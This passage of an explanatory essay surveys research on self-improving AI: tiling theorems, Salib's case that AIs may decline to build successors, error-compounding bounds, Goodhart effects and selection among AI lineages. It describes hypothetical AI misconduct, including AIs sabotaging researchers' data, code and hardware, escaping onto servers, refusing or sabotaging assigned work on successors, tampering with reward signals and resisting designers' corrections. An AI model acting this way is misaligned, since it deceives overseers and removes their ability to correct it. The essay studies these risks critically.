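For example, if the best later option is worth 100 points and "whatever I choose later" is worth only 97, the agent expects to gain at most 3 points by fixing the choice now. The error doesn't grow, because the original proof uses the requirement only once and every later step is an exact equality. This assumes that the original proof is correct and its other assumptions hold exactly. The limit applies only to the agent's own valuation, not to how much the modification matters to anyone else, so for a gain of 3 points an agent might make a change that its first creator would hate.

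### What the theorems leave out

None of these three tiling theorems is about a more capable successor. The agent and its later self share a utility function, initial beliefs and a decision rule, and they choose from a fixed list of actions. The agent also finds the best option by its own estimates, however much calculation this takes, so greater intelligence would be of no use to it. Real agents can't do all the calculation, which gives them a reason to build smarter successors. The theorems therefore establish trust partly by leaving out the main reason for self-improvement.

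Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches, and argue that a realistic theorem must cover agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations. They offer some conjectures about how to do this, but no proof. They also suspect that an agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself is a good idea, because it will never have observed all the consequences.

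Even where they apply, the theorems allow an agent to change. An agent with no strict preference for modifying itself may still be indifferent, and so might modify itself for no particular reason. The theorems also apply to any utility function, so an AI that hoards books could trust itself to go on hoarding them.

### An AI that declines to improve

A creator that can't trust a successor could decide not to build one. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons to make this choice. The standard argument that AI endangers humanity has three premises: aligning powerful systems is hard, a highly capable system can have almost any goal, and almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Salib argues that these premises apply equally when the creator is an AI. A more capable successor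 could destroy or disempower the AI that built it, just as it could humans.

This puts two of Omohundro's drives in conflict, since improving an AI's abilities might not be worthwhile if doing so endangers its goals. Suppose the library's AI expects to score 80 if it stays as it is, 130 with a successor that shares its goals, and 0 with one that doesn't. It should build the successor only if the chance of shared goals is above 80/130, or about 62%.

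Salib doubts that an AI could easily be this confident. In his example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips. It makes them by bending metal, and comes to value bending for its own sake. The AI then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting the metal is more efficient, and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, so it is an improvement by the standard of the training objective. But the first AI cares about bending metal rather than paper clips, so it would regard the successor as a dangerous failure. It would have to find its real goal in its own weights before it could copy that goal to a successor.

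Salib also cites an experiment with an AI that learned to collect keys and open chests in an environment where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of the keys. The experiment shows that training can produce a goal other than the intended one, but not how often this would happen to an AI that was training its own successor and knew about the problem.

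In Salib's account, whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning the systems it builds.

| Order in which the abilities emerge | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align its successors |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without stopping |
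| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align its successors |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it has both of the other abilities |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks the third order is the most likely, because the easier abilities seem to be parts of the harder ones. To recognise the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement requires that understanding plus expertise in machine learning. Alignment is probably harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is also aligned. Humans fit this pattern, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. In 2024, Salib found that GPT-4 could also explain the argument,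 including the version about AIs that build other AIs.

He concludes that progress would level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". That condition matters a lot, because a company can have its AI work on the next model even if the AI doesn't want a successor. The AI's reluctance wouldn't stop the company unless the AI refused to do the work or sabotaged it.

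An AI might also improve itself without recognising any risk. It could try many small changes and keep whatever scored best on some test, without representing its own goals. Salib regards such tools as a serious danger but leaves them out of his definition of self-improvement, which covers only systems that act as rational agents. That restriction is reasonable in a reply to the classic argument, which is about rational agents, but it makes his conclusion much narrower than his title.

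### How long caution would last

Even an agent of the kind Salib has in mind could make cautious improvements, such as buying faster chips. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but thinks that even this could change an AI's priorities. For example, a simulated human brain running at very high speed would struggle to deal with objects in the slower outside world, and might start to care about different things. He adds that humans would more easily notice an AI that had to build a chip factory.

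These are fair points, but a cautious AI doesn't need certainty. In the example with scores of 80, 130 and 0, it needs a 62% chance of keeping its goals, and the actual chance is presumably much higher for a modest increase in speed. The improvements could also add up, because a faster AI can do more alignment research before its next upgrade. It can also experiment on isolated copies that don't control anything. So Salib's pause might end fairly soon, with the AI's goals intact.

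Some critics argue that the pause would protect humans least from badly aligned AIs, which pose the most danger. An AI that only wants paper clips might find it easy to verify that its successor wants them too. An AI with the full range of human values would be more cautious because it would have more to check and more to lose. If this is right, badly aligned AIs would improve faster than well aligned ones.

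That conclusion is convincing for an AI that keeps a short, explicit goal in its code. It is less convincing for Salib's metal-bending AI, whose goal takes a few words to describe but has no separate place in the network. If the AI can't find its goal or tell whether its successor shares it, a short description won't help much. The critics may be right that fewer values are easier to preserve, but reliably preserving one value could be almost as hard as preserving a thousand.

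An AI may also create a successor because waiting has become worse. Suppose a rival is about to take over the library, so the AI will score 20 instead of 80 if it stays as it is. The chance that the successor shares its goals now only has to exceed 20/130, or about 15%. If the AI expected its developers to delete it and undo its work, almost any chance would be enough.

*Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI*, an online essay, illustrates this with a paperclip-maximising AI that has escaped onto a remote server. Its method for aligning its successor with high confidence takes two days. It discovers 1,193 copies of another escaped AI, several of which are recklessly experimenting on themselves. Many of the results don't work or no longer resemble the original, but some seem to have succeeded. The first AI calculates that it will fall permanently behind unless it releases its successor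 within two hours. Although it understands the danger, as Salib would predict, it decides to run a shorter test.

Salib thinks AIs might avoid such races more easily than humans do. They could show each other their code, or predict an exact copy by considering what they would do themselves. The first AIs able to improve themselves might also be few. But reading another AI's code helps only if the reader can tell what that AI will do, which Salib acknowledges may be hard. The reckless AIs in the essay also have little reason to cooperate, because they don't care much about preserving their goals.

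Salib also suggests that the AIs might prevent humans from building more capable systems by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs in their code or damaging their hardware. He presents this as a way in which AIs might succeed where humans fail to coordinate. This is not very reassuring, because AIs that did this would already be deceiving people and acting outside human control, even if they slowed the race.

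An AI that fears its successors may not care about humans. The metal-bending AI declines to build a casting AI because it wants metal bent. When it finds a way to align successors with itself, it will build systems that are better at bending metal, and humans will only have gained time. Salib concludes roughly the same. He thinks the pause would give humans a fighting chance to solve alignment first, and he still wants careful regulation of AI.

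### Settling for partial alignment

*Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* defines solving alignment as having a cheap, scalable method for giving any goal to an AI of any capability, and considers the possibility that no such method ever arrives. In its story, a paperclip-maximising AI wants to use a faster chip, but its network has the wrong structure for the chip, so it needs a successor. The AI can convert its weights automatically, retrain the result with extra rewards for paperclips, and look inside for neurons that represent paperclips. It finds some that seem right, but it understands its own network only vaguely.

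The essay concludes from this that copying makes an AI's task easier than ours, but still hard. Salib thinks the two tasks are about equally hard. The essay is probably closer to right, because an AI that can start from its own weights has an advantage over humans. That advantage shrinks as the successor's design becomes less like the AI's own.

One reader of the essay objects that an AI that can't align messy networks should build something else. Another person points out that messiness comes in degrees. An AI that insists on a successor it can understand has to accept lower performance or do extra work. This burden might stay above some fixed share of its resources for a very long time, and AIs without the requirement would have an advantage. Another reader expects the burden to shrink, because networks with fewer connections are both faster and easier to verify. Nobody in the discussion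 has much evidence for how large the burden would be.

Another comment suggests that if perfect alignment between successive systems is impossible or unstable, it becomes important to develop "forms of weak alignment". Under weak alignment, the successor wouldn't accept unlimited correction from its creator, but the two would cooperate to some extent, and power would pass from one to the other without a fight.

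The comment doesn't develop the idea, but cooperation could let a creator accept much more uncertainty about its successor's goals. In the example of the library's AI, a successor with different goals left it with a score of 0. Suppose such a successor would instead cooperate well enough for the old AI to score 60 by its own count, perhaps by leaving it in charge of one branch. If *p* is the chance that the successor fully shares its goals, building the successor is now worth 130*p* + 60(1 − *p*). This is more than 80 whenever *p* is above about 29%, compared with 62% before. If cooperation guaranteed a score above 80, the AI should build the successor even if it was certain that their goals would differ.

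Making the cooperation last is difficult. The old AI can enforce an agreement while it is the more capable of the two, but after the handover it depends on the successor's willingness to keep it. A successor that valued keeping promises would do so, but the creator would have to make sure that it had this value and passed it on. That is still an alignment problem, though it might be easier than copying a whole set of values, since a promise to leave one branch alone is fairly easy to describe.

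The successor might also cooperate out of self-interest. It may expect to be replaced one day and hope that its own successor will treat it as it treated its creator. But this gives it a reason to cooperate only if the next successor has some reason to follow the precedent, and the last successor in the lineage would have none. Another commenter suggests that AIs could inspect each other's networks and make provably honest agreements. That would be a much firmer basis for trust, but it requires a creator to verify how a more capable successor will behave in situations neither has seen, which is the problem the Vingean principle began with.

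An agreement between two AIs may also do nothing for the first creator. The old library AI and its successor could divide the branches fairly and keep all their promises to each other, but stop lending books.

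## How errors accumulate over many self-modifications

Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its goals assumes that the agent judges each change to itself correctly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models the argument mathematically and works out which agents it covers. Later work allowed the agent to make small mistakes. The loss from some of these mistakes stays the same however long the agent runs, while the loss from others can grow until nothing of value is left.

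### An agent that makes no mistakes

At each time step in the model, the agent acts on the world and chooses the policy, or rule for picking actions, that it will use at the next step. It can keep its current policy or switch to another. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, which changes its behaviour indirectly.

Each step is worth between 0 and 1 to the agent. The agent also discounts the future, multiplying the value of each later step by another factor of γ, which is below 1. If the steps are worth *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ and so on, the total is

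*v*₁ + γ*v*₂ + γ²*v*₃ + ...,

which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, the maximum is 20.

Whether self-modification does harm depends on how the agent evaluates it. A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent should do this immediately and ignore chess from then on. An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes its present policy will keep making its decisions whatever it modifies. It therefore rates all modifications equally and may damage itself by accident.

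A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but knows that the new policy will make the later decisions. It doesn't exploit the bug, because a future self satisfied with any move would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. Suppose a new policy would act badly after some observation. Because the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, adopting that policy has a lower expected value than keeping the present one, so an optimal agent won't adopt it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

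"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that self-modification is harmless "if and only if" the agent anticipates its effects and judges them by its current utility function. The "only if" is a bit strong, since an agent that doesn't anticipate the effects might be lucky and never damage itself.

"Harmless" here means harmless as judged by the original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports wins, because this changes what the agent observes without changing its utility function.

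### Four ways to be slightly wrong

Real agents make mistakes, so Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model but allowed small errors. They measure the loss at step *t* as the difference between the attainable value and the value the agent will actually get, both counted from step *t*. A disaster at step 100 is therefore as bad as the same disaster at step 1.

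The paper covers four kinds of agent. An ε-optimiser has the right values and beliefs, but its choices can be worth up to ε less than the best option. An ε-misaligned agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step. An ε-ignorant agent also optimises perfectly, but its probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to ε. An impatient agent discounts the future too heavily, using a discount factor γ lower than the correct one, γ₀.

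The table gives the most that each agent can lose, with examples for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95.

| Agent | Bound on the loss at step *t* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.12 out of 20 at step 50, 1.6 at step 100, 19.8 at step 149, and 20 from step 150 |
| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.4 out of 20 at every step |
| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 6.4 out of 20 at every step |
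| Impatient | About (2γ₀ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ₀), where γᵏ = ½ | 75 out of 100 at every step, if γ₀ = 0.99 |

A simple example reproduces the misaligned agent's loss. Suppose one plan is worth 1 per step and another is worth 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99. It has no reason to prefer the better plan, so it may choose the worse one every time, losing 0.02 per step, or 0.4 in total after discounting. If each valuation is instead randomly 0.01 too high or too low, the agent values the plans equally only a quarter of the time, and its average loss is 0.1.

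A loss that never grows can still be large. Suppose an AI runs a library and earns 1 point per step for as long as the building stands. It estimates that two ways of storing the books each carry a 1% risk per step of burning the library down. If the true risks are zero and 2%, the AI may well choose the dangerous method, losing about 5.5 of the 20 points that the safe one would earn. Each estimate is off by only 0.01, but the loss is large because a fire ends all future earnings.

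A discount factor that is too low can be worse. At γ = 0.95, the first 14 steps count for slightly more than all later steps combined, so the agent would prefer 14 steps of a perfect library followed by nothing to 14 steps of nothing followed by a perfect library forever. With the correct factor of 0.99, the first plan is worth about 13 points out of 100 and the second about 87.

### Why poor choices can compound

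At step 1, the ε-optimiser's possible loss is 0.01, compared with 0.4 for the misaligned agent. But the bound on its possible loss grows by about 5% per step, passes 0.4 at step 73, and reaches the maximum of 20 at step 150. Making the ε-optimiser ten times more accurate, with ε = 0.001, delays reaching the maximum by only about 45 steps.

The proof is short. Suppose the agent's loss at step *t*, counted from step *t*, is δ. Seen from step 1, discounting reduces this to γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent started within ε of the best it could do, so γᵗ⁻¹δ can't be more than ε. Therefore

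δ ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

The bound grows at every step because γᵗ⁻¹ shrinks. In the example, losing all 20 points at step 150 reduces the value the agent calculates at step 1 by slightly less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 can therefore set up a chain of successors that ends in total failure.

Tětek and colleagues construct such a chain to show that the bound is nearly exact. Each policy in it hands over to the next. With these numbers, the first 149 policies take the good action, and every later one takes the bad action. The loss at step 100 is already about 1.5, but the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong in the world. The loss consists entirely of a failure that is 50 steps away. So although they describe the effect as exponential deterioration, the agent's behaviour needn't get gradually worse. It can be perfect for 149 steps and worthless afterwards, and someone who checked only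 its behaviour would find no problem at step 100. (A gradual decline is also compatible with the bound.)

The misaligned agent avoids this growing loss because, by Everitt and colleagues' theorem, every policy it adopts is still optimal for the same slightly wrong utility function. It may misjudge the plans again at step 100, but by no more than it did at step 1. The ε-optimiser, however, can err when choosing the policy that makes all its later choices. Tětek and colleagues show that the bounds on the losses add up when an agent has several of these flaws, so with any optimisation error, the growing term eventually dominates the combined bound.

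The growing bound assumes only that the *first* policy is within ε of optimal. If every later policy were also within ε, counted from its own step, the loss could never exceed ε. This is the case for an ε-optimiser that can't modify itself. The danger with self-modification is that a choice within ε of optimal now can produce a successor whose later choices fall outside that margin.

The bound also applies only to the average over everything the agent might observe. For example, the agent could adopt a policy that loses 19 of its 20 points after an observation with a 1 in 2,000 chance. The average loss is 0.0095, within the tolerance of 0.01, but an agent that makes this observation loses nearly everything straight away.

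*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines agents that use limited data to decide how to change the way they learn. A change that looks rational on the evidence can move the agent to a family of predictors too large for its data, after which it is no longer guaranteed to learn well.

### What this implies about inexact copies

In this model, slightly wrong values don't get worse through self-modification if the agent optimises perfectly. Its values could start 0.01 off and still be 0.01 off after a million modifications. This is a problem for the argument that small differences in values must build up over a long lineage.

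But the agent in the model makes no copying errors, because it always gets exactly the next policy it chooses. A creator whose successor differs slightly from the one it intended has, in effect, made a slightly suboptimal choice. Copying errors are therefore more like the ε-optimiser's errors, which can compound, than like the misaligned agent's.

How fast errors add up depends on whether they go in the same direction. Suppose each successor's valuations differ from its creator's by 0.01. If all the errors go in the same direction, they total 0.5 after 50 copies. Putting 0.5 into the formula for a misaligned agent gives a possible loss of 2 × 0.5/0.05 = 20, which is all the value there is to lose. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, most of them cancel out. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of copies, so it is about 0.07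 after 50 copies and reaches 0.5 only after 2,500.

The errors might also shrink as the AIs get better at copying. If the first error is 0.01 and each one is half the size of the last, the total never exceeds 0.02, even though no copy is exact. Shrinking isn't always enough to keep the total bounded. Errors of 0.01, 0.01/2, 0.01/3, 0.01/4 and so on can add up without limit, though so slowly that the total after a million copies is at most about 0.14.

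*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, uses a simpler calculation. If each generation complies with safety requirements 1% less than the one before, compliance falls by about 40% over 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). The survey claims that this arithmetic "applies universally". The arithmetic is correct for a system that loses 1% every generation, but whether real systems do is an empirical question, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that some generations improve. Compliance is also only one part of an AI's behaviour, and a 40% loss could cause anything from slight harm to irreversible damage.

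None of this establishes a ceiling on alignment. The bound on the ε-optimiser limits how bad outcomes can get, and the chain of 149 good policies shows that they can get that bad. Neither result rules out a lineage in which every choice is good, since even an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 might never make one that matters.

### The assumptions behind the bounds

Tětek and colleagues study the worst case because they want to know whether anyone could guarantee an agent's behaviour. They don't claim that a typical ε-optimiser would fail by step 150. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, finds that existing studies haven't established how often real agents drift when nobody is attacking them.

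They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time. Many real agents will have less freedom, although they might eventually achieve almost any change by combining small ones. The errors are idealised too, because none can exceed ε. A real agent might nearly always choose well but occasionally make a huge mistake, which would require a different analysis.

Discounting matters more than any of these. In their slides for a 2021 workshop, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit". The agent neglects step 150 because that step hardly counts when judged from step 1. This is not a problem for anyone who cares that little about the distant future, since the loss measured from the start never exceeds ε. It becomes a problem when people care about the distant future but give the agent a discount factor for some other reason, perhaps because planning so far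 ahead takes too much computation.

A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound reaches the maximum, now 100, only after about 917 steps. Tětek and colleagues leave the case of a fixed period without discounting to future work, but their proof seems to cover it. With γ = 1, a loss of δ at any later step counts as a loss of the full δ at the start, so δ can't exceed ε. It would then be difficult to make ε small, because the agent would have to choose almost perfectly over the whole period.

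Tětek and colleagues point out that an agent's reasoning about its own fallibility is subject to the same errors as the rest of its reasoning, so remembering that it makes mistakes may not protect it. Salib's cautious AI takes a similar precaution when it refuses to build a successor that it can't align. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that can reason about their own fallibility more accurately than about other questions, which might make them more reluctant to change themselves.

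Finally, in this model, nobody outside the agent corrects it. People who could inspect and repair each successor might prevent the loss from growing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* reports a formal result from the paper *Devil's Moltbook* that makes isolation look especially risky. Under that paper's assumptions, a system can't keep evolving, stay completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged at the same time. It is unclear how far any of these results apply to language models. Pu and colleagues treat this as an open question for systems that repeatedly revise their own methods of improvement.

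### When the same error costs more

A lineage of self-improving AIs can copy its goal perfectly, make no mistakes in choosing successors, and still serve its first creator less well as it improves. This can happen because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI with a slightly wrong goal may do fairly well while it is a weak optimiser, but as it gets stronger it can find the outcomes where the goal is most wrong.

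*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for goals that leave something out. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a substitute goal, or proxy, that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps improving the world as measured by that proxy.

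One of their examples is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose that the scores start as below and can't go below zero:

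| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | True value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Full optimisation | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the true value reaches its highest possible level and then falls below where it started. A system too weak to get past the middle row would look perfectly aligned, but its more capable successor, with the same goal, would leave the designers worse off than if they had built nothing.

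The damage in this example is limited because diversity and wellbeing cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general theorem gives conditions under which optimisation can push true value below any given level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, the result holds for every fixed proxy that omits an attribute, however the robot optimises it.

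This doesn't contradict the fixed loss of the ε-misaligned agent. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent's utility function is within ε of the correct one in *every* situation, including those that only a very capable agent could bring about, so even the strongest optimiser can't find a large error. A proxy that ignores wellbeing has no such limit, since it can be almost right about familiar situations and badly wrong about unfamiliar ones. To use the fixed bound for a lineage, the first creator would therefore need to know the largest error its successors could ever exploit, and testing the first few successors wouldn't be enough to establish that.

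Even a limit on the error may not help much if good outcomes are rare. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that giving an agent a small reward for something useful only as a means can cause severe misalignment. Suppose a library's AI earns 100 points for opening a new branch, which it can do about once every 1,000 days after raising the money. By mistake, its goal also gives it 5 points for each day it holds the money. The AI will hold the money forever, because this earns 5 points a day, while opening branches earns about 0.1 points a day on average. The mistaken reward is small compared with the 100 points for a branch, but it is 50 times the average daily reward from opening branches.

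Whether stronger optimisation helps or hurts can also depend on how often extreme errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* compares the distribution of the true goal with the distribution of the proxy's error. If exceptionally good outcomes are common enough relative to exceptionally large errors, the options that score highest on the proxy will mostly be good, and optimisation remains useful. As large errors become relatively more common, choosing the highest-scoring options becomes useless and then harmful. Nobody knows which case applies to a highly capable AI pursuing human values, and the answer may differ between goals.

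Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more pessimistic in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study fixed goals that score outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them. They argue that, in complex environments, a sufficiently capable agent with such a goal will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An agent that acts at random is safe by comparison. For example, a coding agent that submitted random changes to an energy grid's software would struggle to get one accepted. Marklund et al. also find that limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much like stopping at the middle row of the table.

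Their definition of catastrophe depends on a large gap between the value of the world under an agent that knows nothing and its value after a superintelligence has optimised an arbitrary goal. It seems right that the second would usually be much lower, since most ways to rearrange the world would leave little that people care about. But their conclusion is about fixed goals, and a creator might be able to revise the goal before a successor becomes capable enough to exploit the errors in it.

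Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that leaves every attribute missing from its goal unchanged. This works in their model, because any gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but it requires the robot to protect things that nobody has told it about. They also consider revising the goal regularly, which can produce guaranteed improvements if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to respond. That last condition gets harder to meet with each more capable successor, since people won't necessarily respond any faster.

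## What selection among successors does to their values

A company that builds self-improving AI can run many successors side by side, give more computing power to the ones that do well, and switch off the rest. This can change which values are common among its AIs even if every AI copies its own values perfectly, because AIs with some values leave more copies than AIs with other values.

Biologists call this selection, and they measure an organism's fitness by how many offspring it has. For an AI, fitness is the share of resources that its design receives for making successors. A fit AI needn't have good values or even be very capable. One that flatters the person who allocates computing power may be very fit.

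### Selection and copying in one equation

Suppose a company runs its libraries with equal numbers of discreet and nosy AIs. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how much they care about readers' privacy, the discreet AIs score 8 and the nosy ones score 2. The nosy AIs track readers, which increases lending, so the company gives each of them three units of computing power for successors and gives each discreet AI only one. Three quarters of the next generation therefore descend from nosy AIs. If every copy is exact, the average score falls from 5 to 3.5.

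The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, separates changes like this one from changes due to inexact copying. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *w* is fitness, *z* is the trait, a bar means an average, and Δ means a change. The selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if AIs with more of the trait tend to get more resources, and negative if they tend to get less. The copying term, E(*w* Δ*z*), is the average difference in the trait between successors and their creators, weighted by the creators' fitness. In the example, average fitness is 2, the selection term is −3 and the copying term is 0, so the average score changes by −3/2.

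Suppose that every successor is 1 point more concerned about privacy than its creator. The copying term becomes 2, which offsets most of the loss from selection, and the average score falls by only half a point. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes the more familiar case in biology, where selection improves a trait and errors in transmission make it decay.

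The premise that no agent can copy its values exactly concerns only the copying term. That term can be zero even if every copy is wrong, as long as the errors cancel out after weighting. The selection term can ruin the values of a population even if every copy is perfect. Copying errors also create differences for selection to act on. If every AI scores 5 and copies itself exactly, the average stays at 5 whatever the company funds. If half the successors score 4 and half score 6, the average is still 5, but the company can now favour the 4s.

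The equation is true by definition, and some biologists criticize it for this. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that you should always score one more goal than your opponent. Frank accepts that the equation is a mathematical tautology and that it can't predict change over many generations without further assumptions, but he thinks that writing the same change in a different way can reveal a lot about it. A company could still use the equation in hindsight to find out whether its AIs had changed because it funded the wrong ones or because they copied themselves badly, two problems with different remedies.

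### How accurate copying has to be

Selection can protect good values from copying errors, but only up to a point. Manfred Eigen discovered this limit in 1971 while studying how long genomes mutate. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain it with just two types. The fitter type sometimes produces offspring of the other type, which never changes back. Let *q* be the fraction of the fitter type's offspring that are accurate copies. Let σ be its reproductive advantage, meaning its fitness divided by the rate at which the other type replaces itself. The fitter type persists only if

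*q*σ > 1.

Suppose an AI with good values has 1.5 times as many successors as one with bad values, so σ = 1.5. If 60% of its successors keep the good values, *q*σ = 0.9. In a population where every AI starts with good values, the share that has them falls to about 8% after 10 generations and 2% after 20. If 80% keep them, *q*σ = 1.2, and the share settles at 40%. So most of the AIs can end up with bad values even when *q*σ is above the threshold of 1.

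The limit is stricter for complicated values. If each part of a set of values has a 99.9% chance of surviving a copy, then with σ = 1.5 the set can have at most 405 parts and still persist.

The outcome also depends heavily on whether good values bring any advantage. If they don't, σ = 1, and any *q* below 1 is too low to keep inexact copying from wearing alignment away. With *q* = 0.99, the share of AIs with good values would drop below half after 69 generations. But even a small advantage would keep the share from falling towards zero, and it would settle at 49% with σ = 1.02 and at 89% with σ = 1.1. Whoever allocates the resources could provide that advantage if they could tell which AIs had good values.

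Bull and colleagues point out that a population can lose its fitter type without going extinct, because the other type carries on, and that a less fit type can win by being more robust. For example, a type with fitness 3 that copies itself accurately half the time produces 1.5 accurate copies per generation. A type with fitness 2 and 90% accuracy produces 1.8, so it takes over. The threshold is less sharp in real populations. If bad values sometimes change back into good ones, the good ones never disappear completely. But in a small population, good values can disappear by chance even above the threshold.

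Some people think a similar limit applies to self-improving AI. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, kept improving because the rules of the game determined who had won. A model that trains on its own writing and grades it by its own standards has no such check, so errors may enter faster than anything removes them. On this view, a system can keep improving itself only while its errors are corrected faster than they accumulate, and the correction has to come from something the system can't influence. Supporters also think the process might favour designs that stay bad however people try to correct them.

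They concede that the analogy with Eigen's work is structural, not literal. A neural network has no genome, no fixed error rate per symbol and no ideal sequence to lose. They also haven't yet defined "outside influence" precisely enough to measure it, so Eigen's inequality doesn't give a numerical limit for AI. Copies of an AI's files can be almost perfect, so the errors that matter would come from redesigning the AI, which isn't much like random mutation.

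### Harris's tree of programs

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces mutation with design. Its model is an infinite tree in which each point is a program and each branch leads to a successor that the program might design. A successor can be completely different from its creator, and no program ever appears twice. There are plenty of possible programs, since the number that fit in one terabyte has more than 2 trillion digits.

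Humans control only part of the process. They can't choose which successors a program proposes, but they can choose how much computing power to give them. Let *Q*ₙₘ be the probability that program *m* proposes program *n*, and let *f*ₘ be the fitness that humans assign to *m*. If *y*ₘ(*t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, then

*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*), summed over all programs *m*.

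If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself and every copy is exact, average fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930. In the library example, average fitness rises from 2 to 2.5, while concern for privacy falls.

The theorem doesn't apply to Harris's programs, because they don't copy themselves exactly. Suppose each program designs a single successor that is slightly less fit than itself. Fitness then falls forever, and selection can't prevent this because there are no alternatives to select from. Harris points out that an AI could design a less fit successor because a temporary loss could be a necessary step towards long-term success.

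What matters in the long run is therefore how well a program's descendants do, which Harris measures with the lineage exponent. If *Z*(*s*) is the total amount of a program's descendants after *s* generations, starting from one unit of the program, the exponent is the limit of

*Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*)

as *s* grows. This is the average growth factor per generation. It is a geometric mean, so a lineage whose average fitness alternates between 4 and 1 has an exponent of 2, not 2.5.

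Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After three generations, B's is larger, and after ten the ratio is 512 to 3 in B's favor. Someone who funded programs for their immediate results would have wrongly expected A's lineage to dominate.

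A program's exponent can't be lower than that of any of its descendants, because their success counts as part of its own. So each generation can keep or lose the original program's potential, but can't add to it. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and fitness rises or falls by 1/2 in the next generation, then by 1/4, then by 1/8 and so on. A lineage that always rises approaches 2 without reaching it. One that rises twice and then falls can never get past 1.75, even if it rises in every later generation, so its share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing.

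(When the growth factor keeps fluctuating over longer and longer periods, the limit may not exist. Harris then uses an upper and a lower exponent.)

### Near-exact copying as an assumption

Harris next considers what would make fitness rise reliably. He defines η-preservation as the condition that every program has at least some fixed probability η of designing a successor no less fit than itself. This guarantees that long-run growth is at least η times the highest fitness any program can reach, but that minimum may be very low. If η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 10, the guaranteed growth factor is only 1. Average fitness may also rise and fall forever.

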